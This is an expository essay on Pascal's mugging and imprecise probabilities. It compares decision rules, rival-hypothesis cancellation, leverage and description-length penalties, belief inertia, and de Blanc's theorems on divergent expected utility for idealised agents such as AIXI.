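Defenders of Pascal's wager have tried to exclude invented gods. Jeff Jordan would ignore any god without a living religious tradition behind him. Pasternack thinks unbelievers have no reason to accept that test, and looks for limits within the wager itself. For example, a wagerer can't coherently choose a god who punishes wagering. He also suggests, following Kant, that practical reason presupposes a just universe, which would exclude a god who grants eternal joy for wearing purple slippers.

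These filters don't help the mugger. No tradition supports him, and offering 10^18 happy days for a wallet is much like offering eternal joy for slippers. The ban on gods who punish wagering also doesn't exclude a being who rewards Pascal for keeping his wallet, because Pascal can calculate and still refuse the mugger.

### A stranger joins the mugger

*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) applies the same idea to the mugging, in a continuation of Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal at first offers a range of probabilities with an upper end of 10^-16, but the solution doesn't use the range. As he is about to hand over his wallet, a stranger suggests that one of the mugger's companions might reward him with 10^18 happy days for refusing. The mugger calls this outlandish, and Pascal replies that the mugger's offer is no less so.

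Hiller and Hasan claim that, in general, the unlikely outcomes of paying can be paired with unlikely outcomes of refusing that have the same probability and value, so an agent may ignore both sets. The mugger draws attention to one set and leaves the other out of the calculation. When both are included, the only remaining difference is that Pascal loses his wallet if he pays, so he should refuse, and he can go on maximizing expected utility.

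This differs from ignoring small probabilities in general, which Hiller and Hasan think is irrational. Driving a car slightly raises the risk of climate harm, and that risk counts because no matching chance of good cancels it. Their mugger asks about the danger that he will knock Pascal out, which one can divide into tiny chances that he does it in each quadrillionth of a second. Those chances count too, because stepping away from him reduces them all.

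Let p be the probability that paying brings U happy days and q the probability that refusing does. These two hypotheses can't both be true in the same case.

| Paired promises | Payment rewarded (p) | Refusal rewarded (q) | Neither (1 − p − q) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | U − c | −c | −c | pU − c |
| Refuse | 0 | U | 0 | qU |

Paying has the higher expected utility when

(p − q)U > c, that is, p − q > c/U

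This is Duncan's condition with a wallet in place of worldly happiness. If p equals q, paying is worse by exactly c, whatever the mugger promises. But if p is 10^-16 and q is one per cent smaller, paying and refusing tie at a promise of 10^18 days. At 10^30 days, paying is better if p exceeds q by more than one part in a hundred trillion. The stranger concedes that if the totals on the two sides were unequal, perhaps Pascal should take the offer.

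### Small differences

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), Dylan Balfour had already argued against the idea that remote possibilities balance out. In the paper's example, a stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret group is preparing a plague, and that buying one more pint will keep a brewery's vaccine laboratory running. The descendant thinks there is one chance in a billion that the plague is real and, if it is, one in a million that the pint will make the difference. The future could hold ten quadrillion (10^16) lives, so the pint saves an expected ten lives. Even if humanity is 99 per cent likely to die out later, the pint still saves an expected tenth of a life, so the descendant buys it.

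The stranger then points out that every act carries a risk of this kind. Driving to one of two grocery shops takes Pascal past a diplomatic building, where he might collide with an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers with a story in which the other shop is the dangerous one, because its bright orange packaging makes people, including future political leaders, more impulsive. He concludes that the risks might as well be equal, so he can choose whichever shop he prefers. The stranger replies that the two stories needn't be equally plausible, and that even the smallest difference in probability settles the choice.

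Hiller and Hasan reply in a note that their argument works against Balfour only where the risks really are symmetrical, and that they think at least some are. They don't say how to establish this. The pub's Pascal has no idea which of the two shops is riskier and no evidence that they are equally risky. Treating the risks as equal is like treating a coin one knows nothing about as fair.

The difficulty is worse for a machine that computes probabilities from program length, like the one Yudkowsky imagined. If a world where refusing earns the reward takes one more bit to describe than a world where paying does, the first world is half as probable as the second. If p is 10^-16, the standard promise is then worth 49 days more than the wallet.

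Hiller and Hasan use Bayes' theorem to argue that the mugger's promise to reward payment shouldn't make Pascal more confident that the mugger has the powers he claims, even though nobody has promised to reward refusal. They reason that a being who could hand out quadrillions of happy days would hardly need a wallet, whereas an ordinary crook would, so the attempt to get the wallet is evidence against the powers.

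This reply is right that the offer can make the powers less likely, but it doesn't settle whether paying is more likely to be rewarded than refusing. Suppose Pascal initially thinks there is one chance in 10^13 that a given stranger has such powers, and that only one in a million of those who have them are traders, who give happy days in return for wallets. Traders always make the offer, other powerful beings never do, and one ordinary stranger in a thousand does. When Pascal hears the offer, his credence that the man has the powers falls from 10^-13 to about 10^-16, because the offer rules out every powerful being who isn't a trader. But his credence that the man is a trader who will reward payment rises from 10^-19 to about 10^-16, because traders are a thousand times as likely as ordinary strangers to make the offer.

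How the offer affects the rival's probability depends on who he is. If he is a silent onlooker who rewards refusal, and was as probable as the trader to begin with, the offer leaves his probability at 10^-19, and Pascal should pay. If he is a tester, who makes the same offer to find out who can resist it, the offer raises his probability as much as the trader's. The balance then depends on whether the tester was as probable as the trader before the offer. Hiller and Hasan's remark that such a being wouldn't need the wallet favours the tester, but the plain meaning of the words favours the trader. It is hard to see what could fix the ratio of their probabilities to within one per cent. As with Duncan's two gods, it seems that p may be greater or smaller than q.

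### A range for each claim

Suppose, then, that p and q both lie between a and b, and that they can vary independently, so that the credal set contains functions on which p is high and q low, and others on which it is the other way round. The advantage of paying is (p − q)U − c. It is lowest when p = a and q = b, and highest when p = b and q = a:

from −(b − a)U − c to (b − a)U − c

At the standard values, it ranges from about −101 to about +99 happy days. The table compares this range with the case of a mugger who has no rival.

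| Promise U | Advantage of paying, mugger alone | Advantage of paying, mugger and rival |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | −0.99999 to −0.9 | −1.1 to −0.9 |
| 10^18 | −0.99 to 99 | −101 to 99 |
| 10^21 | 9 to 99,999 | −99,991 to 99,989 |

A lone mugger who promised more than 10^20 days left Pascal no choice under maximality or E-admissibility. With a rival in the picture, the lower end of the advantage is negative at every U, so Pascal may always refuse, even though a is positive. He needs a rival hypothesis with a reward as large as the mugger's latest figure, but that costs him nothing, since he can think of a larger number as easily as the mugger can. (Black and Grey gave no such protection against a coin toss, because both of them rewarded payment.)

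Both rules also let him pay whenever (b − a)U is at least c, which is true of any promise above about 10^16 days. Paying is therefore optional if the ranges are independent, whereas it would be a mistake if the probabilities cancelled exactly. If the risks at Balfour's shops were exactly equal, Pascal should go to the one he finds more convenient. If he merely can't compare the risks, he may go to either, even if the difference in convenience were ten times as large. If expected value were the only consideration, even the murder that Balfour's stranger warns of might be neither required nor forbidden.

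Gamma-maximin does give a verdict, which is to refuse at any stakes. The lowest expected utility is aU − c for paying and aU for refusing, so refusing comes out ahead by c. At the standard promise, the values are −0.99 for paying and 0.01 for refusing, and at 10^21 days they are 9 and 10.

The same happens with threats, which Gamma-maximin handled badly before. Let p now be the probability that the mugger takes away T happy days if Pascal refuses, and q the probability that some rival takes away T if he pays. The expected utility of paying is −qT − c, and that of refusing is −pT. Their lowest values are −bT − c and −bT, or −101 and −100 at the standard stakes. Pascal therefore refuses, whereas he would have paid a lone mugger to avert the same threat.

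When a lone mugger makes the standard promise, Pascal should pay under minimax regret, and under optimism-pessimism at almost any degree of optimism. If the mugger has a rival and their ranges are equal, these rules also favour refusing. The largest regret from paying is then 2c greater than the largest regret from refusing, and the optimism-pessimism score for refusing is higher by c at any degree of optimism.

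Under Gamma-maximin, a rival can offset the mugger only by making the same kind of claim. Suppose the mugger threatens to take away 10^18 days, and the rival promises 10^18 days for refusing instead of punishing payment. With a single credence, the two claims would still cancel if p = q. But if p and q vary independently, the lowest expected utility of refusing is aU − bT = 0.01 − 100 = −99.99, and that of paying is −1, so Pascal pays. He still judges threats by their upper probability and promises by their lower, so the rival's promise can't offset the mugger's threat, although a rival's threat to punish payment can.

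### Ranges that differ slightly

Equal ranges are as much an idealisation as equal probabilities. Give the mugger's claim the range from a₁ to b₁ and the rival's the range from a₂ to b₂. Under Gamma-maximin, Pascal now pays for a promise when

(a₁ − a₂)U > c

and pays to avert a threat when

(b₁ − b₂)T > c

Only the gap between the lower ends of the ranges matters for a promise, and only the gap between the upper ends matters for a threat. In the table, the rival keeps the standard range of 10^-20 to 10^-16.

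| Mugger's range, compared with the rival's | Pays for a promise above | Pays to avert a threat above |
|---|---|---|
| The same | no amount | no amount |
| 1 per cent higher at both ends | 10^22 | 10^18 |
| Twice as high at both ends | 10^20 | 10^16 |
| 1 per cent lower at the bottom, 1 per cent higher at the top | no amount | 10^18 |
| Half as high at both ends | no amount | no amount |

An upper end one per cent higher is enough for the mugger to win with a threat just above the standard one. If his word raises the upper end at all, he only has to threaten more. The fourth row is stranger, because Pascal pays to avert the threat even though he finds the mugger no more credible than the rival on the whole, only a little harder to assess. Gamma-maximin therefore has the same trouble as exact cancellation, because large stakes magnify any difference in the mugger's favour, even one between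 two endpoints as uncertain as these.

Maximality is much less sensitive. Paying becomes obligatory only if it is better even with p at its lowest and q at its highest, that is, if

(a₁ − b₂)U > c

A promise can satisfy this only if the mugger's whole range lies above the rival's. The ranges overlap in every row of the table, so Pascal may refuse whatever the mugger offers or threatens. If his evidence put p between 10^-18 and 10^-16 and q between 10^-22 and 10^-20, he would have to pay for promises of more than about 1.01 × 10^18 days.

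This result assumes that p and q can vary independently, which is open to doubt. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal remarks that two scenarios which both bend the laws of nature aren't independent. Someone who becomes more open to traders from the Seventh Dimension should probably become more open to testers from there too. In the extreme case, every function in the set gives the two claims the same probability, though that probability differs between functions. Paying is then worse by c on every function, so all the rules forbid it. The two claims cancel exactly even though neither has an exact credence, and this may be the best way to understand Hiller and Hasan's position.

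But a link between the claims can also favour the mugger. Suppose every function in the set makes his claim one per cent more probable than the rival's, because each gives his word a little weight. The ranges for p and q still overlap almost completely, as in the second row of the table. But the advantage of paying is now 0.01 × qU − c, and q is never below 10^-20, so once U exceeds 10^22, paying is better on every function and even maximality requires Pascal to pay.

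For refusing to be permissible under maximality, Pascal needs at least one function in his set on which refusing is as likely to be rewarded as paying. A person who takes the tester seriously has such a function, and the mugger can't remove it by naming a larger number. To remove it, he would need evidence that beings like him keep their word more often than they test people, which one conversation doesn't provide.

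## Should the lower probability be zero, or shrink as the claimed stakes grow?

Without a rival, Pascal may refuse every promise only if the lower probability of the mugger's claim is zero, or if it shrinks at least as fast as the promise grows. No evidence can raise a lower probability of zero. Pascal can still learn from evidence if the lower probability shrinks as the promise grows, but it is hard to justify making it shrink except as a way to resist muggers.

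Write a(U) and b(U) for the lower and upper probabilities of the claim "I can deliver U happy days, and I will if you pay". Until now these stayed the same whatever the mugger promised, so he could always name a number larger than c/a. If they can vary with U then, leaving ties aside, maximality permits Pascal to refuse every promise when

a(U) ≤ c/U for every U

and requires him to refuse every promise when

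b(U) < c/U for every U

A precise agent can refuse every promise only if his credence in each one stays below c/U. An agent with a credal set needs only one function in the set to assign each promise a credence below c/U, whatever the other functions assign. He has to defend that low credence only as one his evidence leaves open, not as the correct one.

Rinard's agnostic, whose credence lies strictly between 0 and 1/100, may refuse any finite promise, but the function that permits refusal can differ from one promise to the next, because every function in her set makes it best to pay for a large enough promise. If she faces a finite list of promises, a function that gives the largest one a low enough probability makes it best to refuse them all. But if the promises on the list grow without limit, no function in her set makes it best to refuse them all, so E-admissibility rules out doing so.

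Under Gamma-maximin, a sceptical function helps only against promises.

| Rule | Pascal can refuse every promise if | Pascal can refuse every threat if |
|---|---|---|
| Single credence p | p(U) ≤ c/U | p(T) ≤ c/T |
| Maximality | a(U) ≤ c/U | a(T) ≤ c/T |
| Gamma-maximin | a(U) ≤ c/U | b(T) ≤ c/T |

A Gamma-maximin agent can resist threats only if every function in his set is sceptical, which is as demanding as what a precise agent needs.

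### A lower probability of zero

Duncan objects that ranges starting at zero are dogmatic. He is not a believer, but he says he would become one if a voice boomed from above and a sea parted in front of him and many independent witnesses, some with cameras. A proof of Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number greater than three is the sum of two primes) written in the sky would also convince him. But a range that starts at zero would still start at zero after all this evidence. Duncan therefore thinks Hájek's "skeptical agnostic" should be called a "dogmatic agnostic".

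Hájek suggested that such a range might reflect the bets a person is prepared to make. For example, she might refuse to pay anything for a ticket that wins $1 if God exists, and refuse to sell one for less than some positive price. Duncan replies that this shows only that some people have such a range, not that it is rational to have one. He asks whether it could be rational to refuse to spend a penny on a bet that pays $100 million if God exists.

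The bet is a weaker objection to a lower probability of zero when it concerns the mugger. Paying a penny for a chance of $100 million is worthwhile only if the probability of winning is above 10^-10. Pascal's upper probability is 10^-16, so he would refuse the bet even though his range doesn't include zero. Duncan could raise the prize to more than 10^18 dollars, which would make the bet worth a penny even at a probability of 10^-20, but then the bet would itself be a Pascal's mugging. Also, someone whose range starts at zero has to refuse the bet only under a rule like Gamma-maximin. Maximality permits her to take it if her upper probability is high enough.

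The failure to learn is harder to excuse. Suppose Pascal observes something that is L times as probable if the mugger's claim is true as it is if the claim is false. A function that gave the claim probability p now gives it

p′ = Lp / (Lp + 1 − p)

If p is 0, then p′ is also 0, however large L is. A credence function with p = 0 leaves the set only if Pascal learns something to which that function assigned probability 0, for example by receiving the promised days.

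Some philosophers accept a principle called regularity, which forbids giving probability zero to any contingent proposition. Rinard's version requires each function in the set to make a contingent proposition more probable than a contradiction and less probable than a tautology. Neiva accepts such a rule only for initial credences, and mainly when there are finitely many possibilities.

But regularity doesn't solve the problem, because a range can come arbitrarily close to zero without including it, as the range of Rinard's agnostic does. When L is greater than 1, p′ is always less than Lp. So if the agnostic receives evidence with L = 10^30, a function that started at 10^-60 ends below 10^-30, and one that started at 10^-90 ends below 10^-60. Her set contains functions with credences as close to zero as one likes, so the updated set does too. Her lower probability is still zero after evidence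 of any finite strength, even though the credence of every function in the set has risen.

Evidence can raise the upper end of the range even though the lower end stays at zero. If Pascal's range runs from 0 to 10^-16, evidence with L = 10^20 extends it to 0.9999. Neiva observes that new evidence can therefore widen an agent's range, and that if the range ever narrowed to a single number, that number would have to be zero. Under Gamma-maximin, Pascal would still have to refuse any promise, even after watching a sea part, whereas under maximality he could refuse or pay.

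### Belief inertia

Belief inertia is the failure of a range of credences to respond to evidence. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* begins with an example from Joyce. A coin has an unknown bias, and the agent's set includes every credence function that her evidence allows, so her credence in heads covers everything between 0 and 1. She then sees 500 heads and 500 tails. Each function moves towards one half, but for every number between 0 and 1, some function was biased enough at the start to end up there. Her credence in heads on the next toss therefore still covers the whole range. Joyce accepts this because he thinks someone who knows nothing about the coin also doesn't know how the tosses should change her opinion.

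Vallinder proves that excluding extreme opening credences isn't enough to restore learning. Suppose that every function must start with a credence in heads between 0.1 and 0.9, and must give some probability to every interval of possible biases. One such function treats the coin as if it had already landed heads 1,700 times in 10,000 tosses. Its opening credence is 0.17, and after the 500 heads and 500 tails its credence is 2,200/11,000, or 0.2. For every other value between 0.1 and 0.9, some function changes slowly enough to end up there, so the agent's range can widen but never narrow.

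What restores learning is a limit on stubbornness. If no function may act as if it had already seen more than ten tosses, the range after the thousand real ones runs only from about 0.495 to 0.505. (Vallinder suggests limiting the ratio of imaginary heads to imaginary tails instead, but this seems not to work. The stubborn function above has a ratio of about one to five, and a limit on the ratio does nothing to limit the number of imaginary tosses.)

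A lower probability that starts above zero can still stay low if the set contains stubborn functions, which barely change in response to evidence. Suppose Pascal meets a thousand men who claim to come from the Seventh Dimension, and all of them keep their promises. If his set includes every function whose initial credence that such a man would keep his promise was between 10^-20 and 10^-16, then on some of these functions the thousand kept promises are a fluke, and the credence that the next man will keep his is still in that range.

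Vallinder argues more broadly that inertia affects nearly everything if, as Joyce holds, a credal set must include all and only the functions compatible with the evidence. Before any evidence comes in, almost no function is ruled out. The requirement to match one's credence to known chances excludes few functions, because it only fixes what to believe if one learns a chance, and the agent begins with a range from 0 to 1 for every theory that might tell her about that chance. She ends up with a maximally wide range for any proposition that her evidence neither entails nor contradicts. Regularity changes only whether the range includes its endpoints.

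If Pascal let the probability that any promise is kept range from 0 to 1, then under Gamma-maximin he would never pay the mugger. But he would also refuse to pay a baker today for a loaf tomorrow, so his refusal of the mugger would not depend on anything specific to the mugger's offer.

Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, points out another odd consequence of inertia. An agent's opinion may depend on whether she became aware of a possibility before or after getting the evidence. For example, if Pascal saw the sky open and only then thought of the Seventh Dimension, he might settle on a range from 0.1 to 0.9 for its existence. Had he thought of it earlier, with a range starting at zero, the same sight would have left the lower end at zero.

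Several philosophers think that inertia can be avoided. Bradley, in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that it doesn't arise for a large class of imprecise credences, and Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, proposes preventing it by constraining the whole credal set. *Evidentialism inertia and imprecise probability* (2024) defends a different theory of interval probabilities, Henry Kyburg's, as a way to avoid inertia in a very broad range of circumstances. Vallinder would either let people choose their initial credal sets more freely or attach weights to the credence functions in the set, so that the weights can change even when the range of probabilities doesn't.

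These proposals may well rescue imprecise credences as a theory of belief, but they are less useful against the mugger. If a proposal removes the functions that assign probabilities closest to zero, the lower probability becomes positive. The mugger can then name a number above c/a again if that lower probability is the same for every promise. If a proposal keeps those functions but gives them little weight, Pascal needs a decision rule that specifies how much weight is enough to justify refusing.

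### Probabilities that fall as the promise rises

Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, compares the mugging to a game. One player names a number n, the other then names a number m, and the second player wins if m × 1/n is greater than 1. Nobody should agree to go first. In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal goes first by announcing a probability of one in 10^16, and the mugger responds by offering 10^18 happy days.

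According to *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, an online forum post, Baumann's solution is that Pascal should think the mugger less likely to be honest the more utility the mugger offers. Baumann notes that Pascal already reasons this way when he doubts that the man could hand over 20,000 livres, and that the mugger doesn't object.

The forum post rejects the solution because the mugger would use the same magic to produce any number of happy days. Let M be the claim that the mugger can deliver any finite number of happy days and will keep his word. M implies that he will deliver U, for every U. If Pascal's credence in each of those promises is at most c/U, then his credence in M is at most c/U for every U, so it must be zero. A precise agent whose credence falls this fast must therefore be certain that M is false, while an agent with a credal set needs only a lower probability of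 zero for M. So a lower probability that shrinks this fast as the stakes grow still has to be zero, but only for the claim of unlimited power.

A zero does less harm when it applies only to unlimited power. Suppose a function gives probability k/U, for a small constant k, to the mugger's power extending to at least U days. If the mugger then delivers 10^18 days, the probability that he could deliver 10^30 rises to 10^-12. Pascal can therefore keep learning that the mugger's power is greater than he thought. He can never come to believe that it is unlimited, but no finite series of miracles could show that.

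### Why description length doesn't supply the penalty

A stakes penalty lowers the probability of a claim in proportion to the payoff it asserts. It would be convenient if some independent theory of probability already included one. Solomonoff induction looks promising because it assigns prior probability 2^-K to a hypothesis that takes K bits to describe. When c is 1, this probability is below c/U only if K is greater than log₂ U.

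The probability can easily shrink enough to offset modest stakes. If the mugger's story takes about 60 bits to describe, its probability is low enough to offset a promise of 10^18 happy days. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) says he would be willing to give a probability of less than 10^-18 to a random person having powers over a simulated world, so Bostrom's figures don't trouble him. Even for 10^100 lives, a description of about 332 bits is enough, and he thinks a full description of the mugger, his mind and the laws of his home universe might plausibly take more than that.

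The problem starts when the mugger promises a googolplex lives, where a googolplex is 10 to the power 10^100. To offset those stakes, the description would have to be more than 3 × 10^100 bits long. But a short program can compute a googolplex, so the hypothesis isn't much longer than the one with 10^100 lives. Most numbers of that size have no short description, and a mugger who promised one of those would incur the full penalty, but he can choose one that is easy to describe.

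A credal set doesn't help if it consists only of priors of this kind. Description lengths depend on the programming language, so different languages give different probabilities. But switching between languages changes the length by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever number the mugger names. So for any finite collection of languages, the lower probability stays above c/U when U is large enough and has a short description.

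### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a reason for a stakes penalty that doesn't depend on description length. Very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of a great many others. In Yudkowsky's version, an agent picked at random has a chance of at most 100/X of being among those responsible for the fate of X people. The 100 allows for ten people sharing the responsibility and ten separate decisions settling each person's fate. Anyone who thinks he is in such a position should therefore begin with a suitably low probability that he is. Yudkowsky calls this a "leverage penalty".

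This reasoning suits Yudkowsky's mugger, who offers to save other people, but not Bostrom's, who offers Pascal his own happiness, so that no crowd of other people depends on the decision. Extending it to Bostrom's case would mean counting days instead of people, and arguing that few days in a life of 10^18 days can determine all the rest. That is more contentious, because it treats Pascal's present day as a random pick from a life he almost certainly won't have.

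Yudkowsky's main objection is that a leverage penalty seems to make learning impossible. He imagines a man who refuses to pay five dollars to save a googolplex lives because the prior probability of having that much influence is about one in a googolplex. The mugger then tears open the sky in blue fire and shows his control panel to the whole street. The man still refuses, because overcoming his prior would take about 10^100 bits of evidence, and the chance that his neurons had rearranged themselves to produce the vision would always be greater than one in a googolplex.

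The problem arises without magic too. A few days later, the man's colleague at a physics institute finds simple equations that exactly fit everything known about dark energy. The man rejects them because, if they were true, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people, and present-day people would have an impossible amount of influence.

The penalty does not prevent belief in stakes on the scale of the visible universe. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable galaxies could support 10^80 centuries of life, and puts the prior probability of being among the early humans who decide the galaxies' fate at about 10^-68. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, and human eyes send the brain roughly a million bits a second, so a person can come to believe that he is one of those early humans.

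Yudkowsky later noticed that, for larger numbers, the Muggle had overlooked how the probability rises when the sky opens, even if it stays minute. If the sight is a billion times as likely when the mugger is honest as when he is lying, a probability of one in a googolplex becomes a billion in a googolplex. Multiplied by a googolplex lives, that is an expected billion lives saved, so the Muggle should pay his five dollars while still being practically certain that the mugger is lying. On this reasoning, the value he puts on paying depends on the strength of the evidence and not on the number of lives. Yudkowsky admits that the reasoning seems "overly clever" to him.

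He himself would conclude that the prior had been wrong. An agent with limited reasoning can assign priors wrongly, and strong evidence for something absurdly improbable suggests that he has done so. He should revise the prior only when he actually sees the evidence. Otherwise the mugger could ask him to imagine the sky opening, and infer from his imagined response that his present credence is already high enough.

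Vallinder discusses a rule for credal sets that would have a similar effect. After learning something, the agent discards every function that had assigned it a probability below some threshold. Vallinder objects that the result can depend on the order in which the evidence arrives, that the set may end up empty, and that the rule goes beyond the evidence. The rule would also do little for Pascal, because it would either keep all the functions or discard them all. Suppose there is a 10^-9 probability that the sky will seem to open because of hallucinations and the like. Every function in the standard range then assigns almost exactly that probability to the sky seeming to open, because none assigns the mugger's powers a probability above 10^-16.

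A penalty exactly proportional to the stakes has another weakness. If a function gives a promise of U days the probability k/U, paying has an expected gain of k days whatever the promise. The mugger gains nothing by raising his promise, but he can accept a lower price. In Yudkowsky's example, a man thinks that five dollars is too much for an expected one life saved, compared with what other charities can do. He suggests paying a penny to save one five-hundredth as many people, and the mugger agrees. The probability is now 500 times as high, the expected gain is still one life, and the man pays. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the penalty for description length, which multiplies the expected gain by 2^-K and makes it negligible. Without some such second penalty, the sum over all possible promises also has no finite value. He calls the combination the best prior he can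 see, though he expects someone to find holes in it.

### Discounting weak estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has defended a sceptical adjustment based on experience. A person can learn from her past actions roughly how much good her actions tend to do. She can use this as a prior distribution for the value of a new action, and treat any explicit calculation as a noisy measurement of that value. The noisier the measurement, the closer she should stay to the prior.

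If the prior is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 happy day, and the calculation gives X with a typical error of s, the adjusted estimate is

X / (1 + s²)

At his upper probability, Pascal calculates a gain of 100 happy days before subtracting the cost. He made up the probability on the spot, so the error may be as large as the estimate. If so, the adjusted gain is 100/10,001, or about 0.01 days, and he keeps his wallet. If the mugger raises the promise to 10^21 days, the calculated gain rises to 100,000 days, but if the error grows with it, the adjusted gain falls to 0.00001 days. For a lottery ticket with known odds and the same calculated gain of 100 days, the error might be 0.1, and the adjusted gain is still about 99 days. The adjustment therefore sharply reduces poorly supported estimates and barely changes those based on small known chances, which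 is much of what people hope to get from imprecise credences.

The weak point is the prior. Experience of ordinary decisions is a poor guide to whether sorcerers exist, and someone who relied on it too heavily would dismiss anything unprecedented. A normal distribution also assigns extremely low probabilities to extreme values. With a standard deviation of one day, it would take more than 10^35 bits of evidence to make a gain of 10^18 days believable, far more than Pascal could ever get. Karnofsky also allows a log-normal distribution, which is less extreme, but its probabilities for huge gains still eventually fall faster than 1/U.

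### Evidence that is a thousand times likelier

Suppose Pascal thinks of a number from 0 to 999 and the mugger names it. The mugger would certainly succeed if he had the powers he claims, while an ordinary man would have one chance in a thousand, so a correct answer is 1,000 times more likely if the claim is true. Pascal's probability range for the claim rises from [10^-20, 10^-16] to [10^-17, 10^-13]. If the mugger promises 10^18 days, the lowest expected gain, aU, rises from 0.01 to 10 days.

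Before the trick, maximality allowed him to refuse and Gamma-maximin required it. Afterwards, paying is better by at least 9 days on every probability function, so both rules require him to hand over the wallet. The limit below which he must refuse has dropped from 10^16 days to 10^13, and the limit above which he must pay has dropped from 10^20 days to 10^17. Between the two limits he may do either.

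The table gives the lowest expected gain from paying, in happy days before subtracting the cost, for this fixed lower probability, for a lower probability of zero, and for one inversely proportional to the number of days promised. In the last case, k is set to 0.01 so that the lower probability matches the standard value at 10^18 days.

| Lower probability at the start | U = 10^18, before | U = 10^18, after | U = 10^30, before | U = 10^30, after |
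|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-20 for every promise | 0.01 | 10 | 10^10 | 10^13 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01/U | 0.01 | 10 | 0.01 | 10 |

With the proportional penalty, Pascal can refuse every promise before the trick and must pay for both of these promises after it. That seems better than ignoring the evidence or paying because a mugger names a large number without evidence, but one guess at a three-digit number is little evidence to require.

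Pascal can object that conjurors do this sort of thing. If one in ten ordinary muggers who attempt the trick knows how to do it, the performance is only about ten times more likely if the claim is true. At 10^18 days, the lowest expected gain is then 0.1, so he may still refuse. If his set includes a function that combines a credence of 10^-20 with certainty that any such performance is a trick, the lower probability doesn't move at all. This is the same stubbornness as in Vallinder's coin example. To overcome it, a mugger would need evidence that supports his claim on every function in the set.

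He can also choose a smaller k. Under the proportional penalty, he must pay once the evidence is more than c/k times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. That threshold is 100 for k = 0.01 and a billion for k = 10^-9, and nothing he knows about the Seventh Dimension favours either value of k. If he therefore puts every positive k into his set, the lower probability becomes zero for every promise, and no finite amount of evidence will oblige him to pay.

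## What if the promised payoffs have no upper limit, or are infinite?

If the payoffs are unbounded or infinite, Pascal can refuse only if his credal set contains a probability function under which paying is not worth the price, and some natural credal sets contain no such function. Under other functions, the expected utility of paying may be infinite or undefined. The decision rules assume that expected utilities are finite, and some give no useful answer when they are not.

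### The St Petersburg game

So far the mugger has named a number, which Pascal could compare with c/a. He can also leave the number to chance. Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in 1713, and it takes its name from the journal of the St Petersburg academy, where his cousin Daniel discussed it in 1738. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins 2^n if that happens on toss n. The expected winnings are

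1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite, although every prize is finite and the player has a three-in-four chance of winning no more than 4. In 1728 Gabriel Cramer replied that extra money is worth less and less to someone who already has a lot of it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains that the problem returns if the prizes are units of utility. Bostrom's Pascal counts each happy day the same, so a mugger who pays in happy days needs no further adjustment.

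Richard Jeffrey objected that anyone who offers this game is a liar, because he is pretending to have an indefinitely large bank. Jeffrey may be right about nearly everyone who offers it, but Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson point out that if Pascal gives any positive probability to the offer being genuine, paying has infinite expected utility.

Suppose the mugger caps the game at k tosses and pays nothing if heads hasn't come up by then. The game is then worth k happy days to someone sure the mugger is honest. At a credence of 10^-16, Pascal should hand over his wallet only if the cap is above 10^16 tosses. Without a cap, he should hand it over at any positive credence, however small. Paying is therefore better on every function in the standard range, and all three rules require it.

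### De Blanc's theorems

Even an agent who never meets a mugger may have no finite expected utilities. Yudkowsky had noticed that short programs can describe huge stakes, and the mathematician Peter de Blanc turned the point into a theorem. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, models the environment as an unknown function that takes a natural number as input and returns another. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one. The theorem has three assumptions:

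- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results so far.
- Some computable function of a program's number sets a positive lower bound on the probability of the hypothesis which that program expresses. The probabilities themselves needn't be computable.
- The size of the agent's utility, ignoring its sign, is always at least that of some computable function with no upper limit.

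The sum defining the expected utility of any untried input therefore does not converge, so a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

The proof uses a function B related to the Busy Beaver numbers, where B(x) is the largest output that any of the first x programs gives for the new input. B(x) exceeds any computable function for infinitely many values of x. For each program, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that fits the data and whose utility is at least as large in absolute value as the program's output. The reciprocal of the lower bound on that hypothesis's probability is computable, so B exceeds it infinitely often. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore contribute at least 1 in absolute value to the sum.

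De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent that acts and perceives repeatedly and whose utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of its perceptions. The agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, again with a computable lower bound. Suppose utility is "computably unbounded" from above, meaning roughly that a program can compute arbitrarily high lower bounds on utility from the beginnings of sequences. Then the expected utility of every policy is either +∞ or undefined. If utility is also computably unbounded from below, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. De Blanc considers the assumption that an agent cares only about its perceptions the most questionable, since people care about their families and not just about perceiving them.

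The theorem implies that Pascal's keeping the wallet has no finite expected utility either. If his utility is bounded below but not above, paying, refusing and throwing the wallet in the river all have infinite expected utility. Imprecise credences don't change this if every function in the credal set satisfies de Blanc's assumptions, as program-length priors in different programming languages do. All the acts then tie under every function, so the three rules permit them all.

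Priors based on programs also have a source of imprecision, because some programs stop partway and predict nothing further. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study this in AIXI, an idealised learning agent that Hutter designed around such a prior. They argue that the probability left unassigned when programs stop can represent total ignorance. The prior then corresponds to a credal set of all the probability functions that give each event at least as much probability as the prior does. This imprecision doesn't help Pascal, because every function in the set gives the worlds with enormous payoffs at least as much probability as the prior did. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists for continuous utility functions, but their model allows only finitely many actions and percepts at each step. Under that condition, any continuous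 utility function with finite values is bounded, so the proof doesn't cover finite payoffs with no upper limit.

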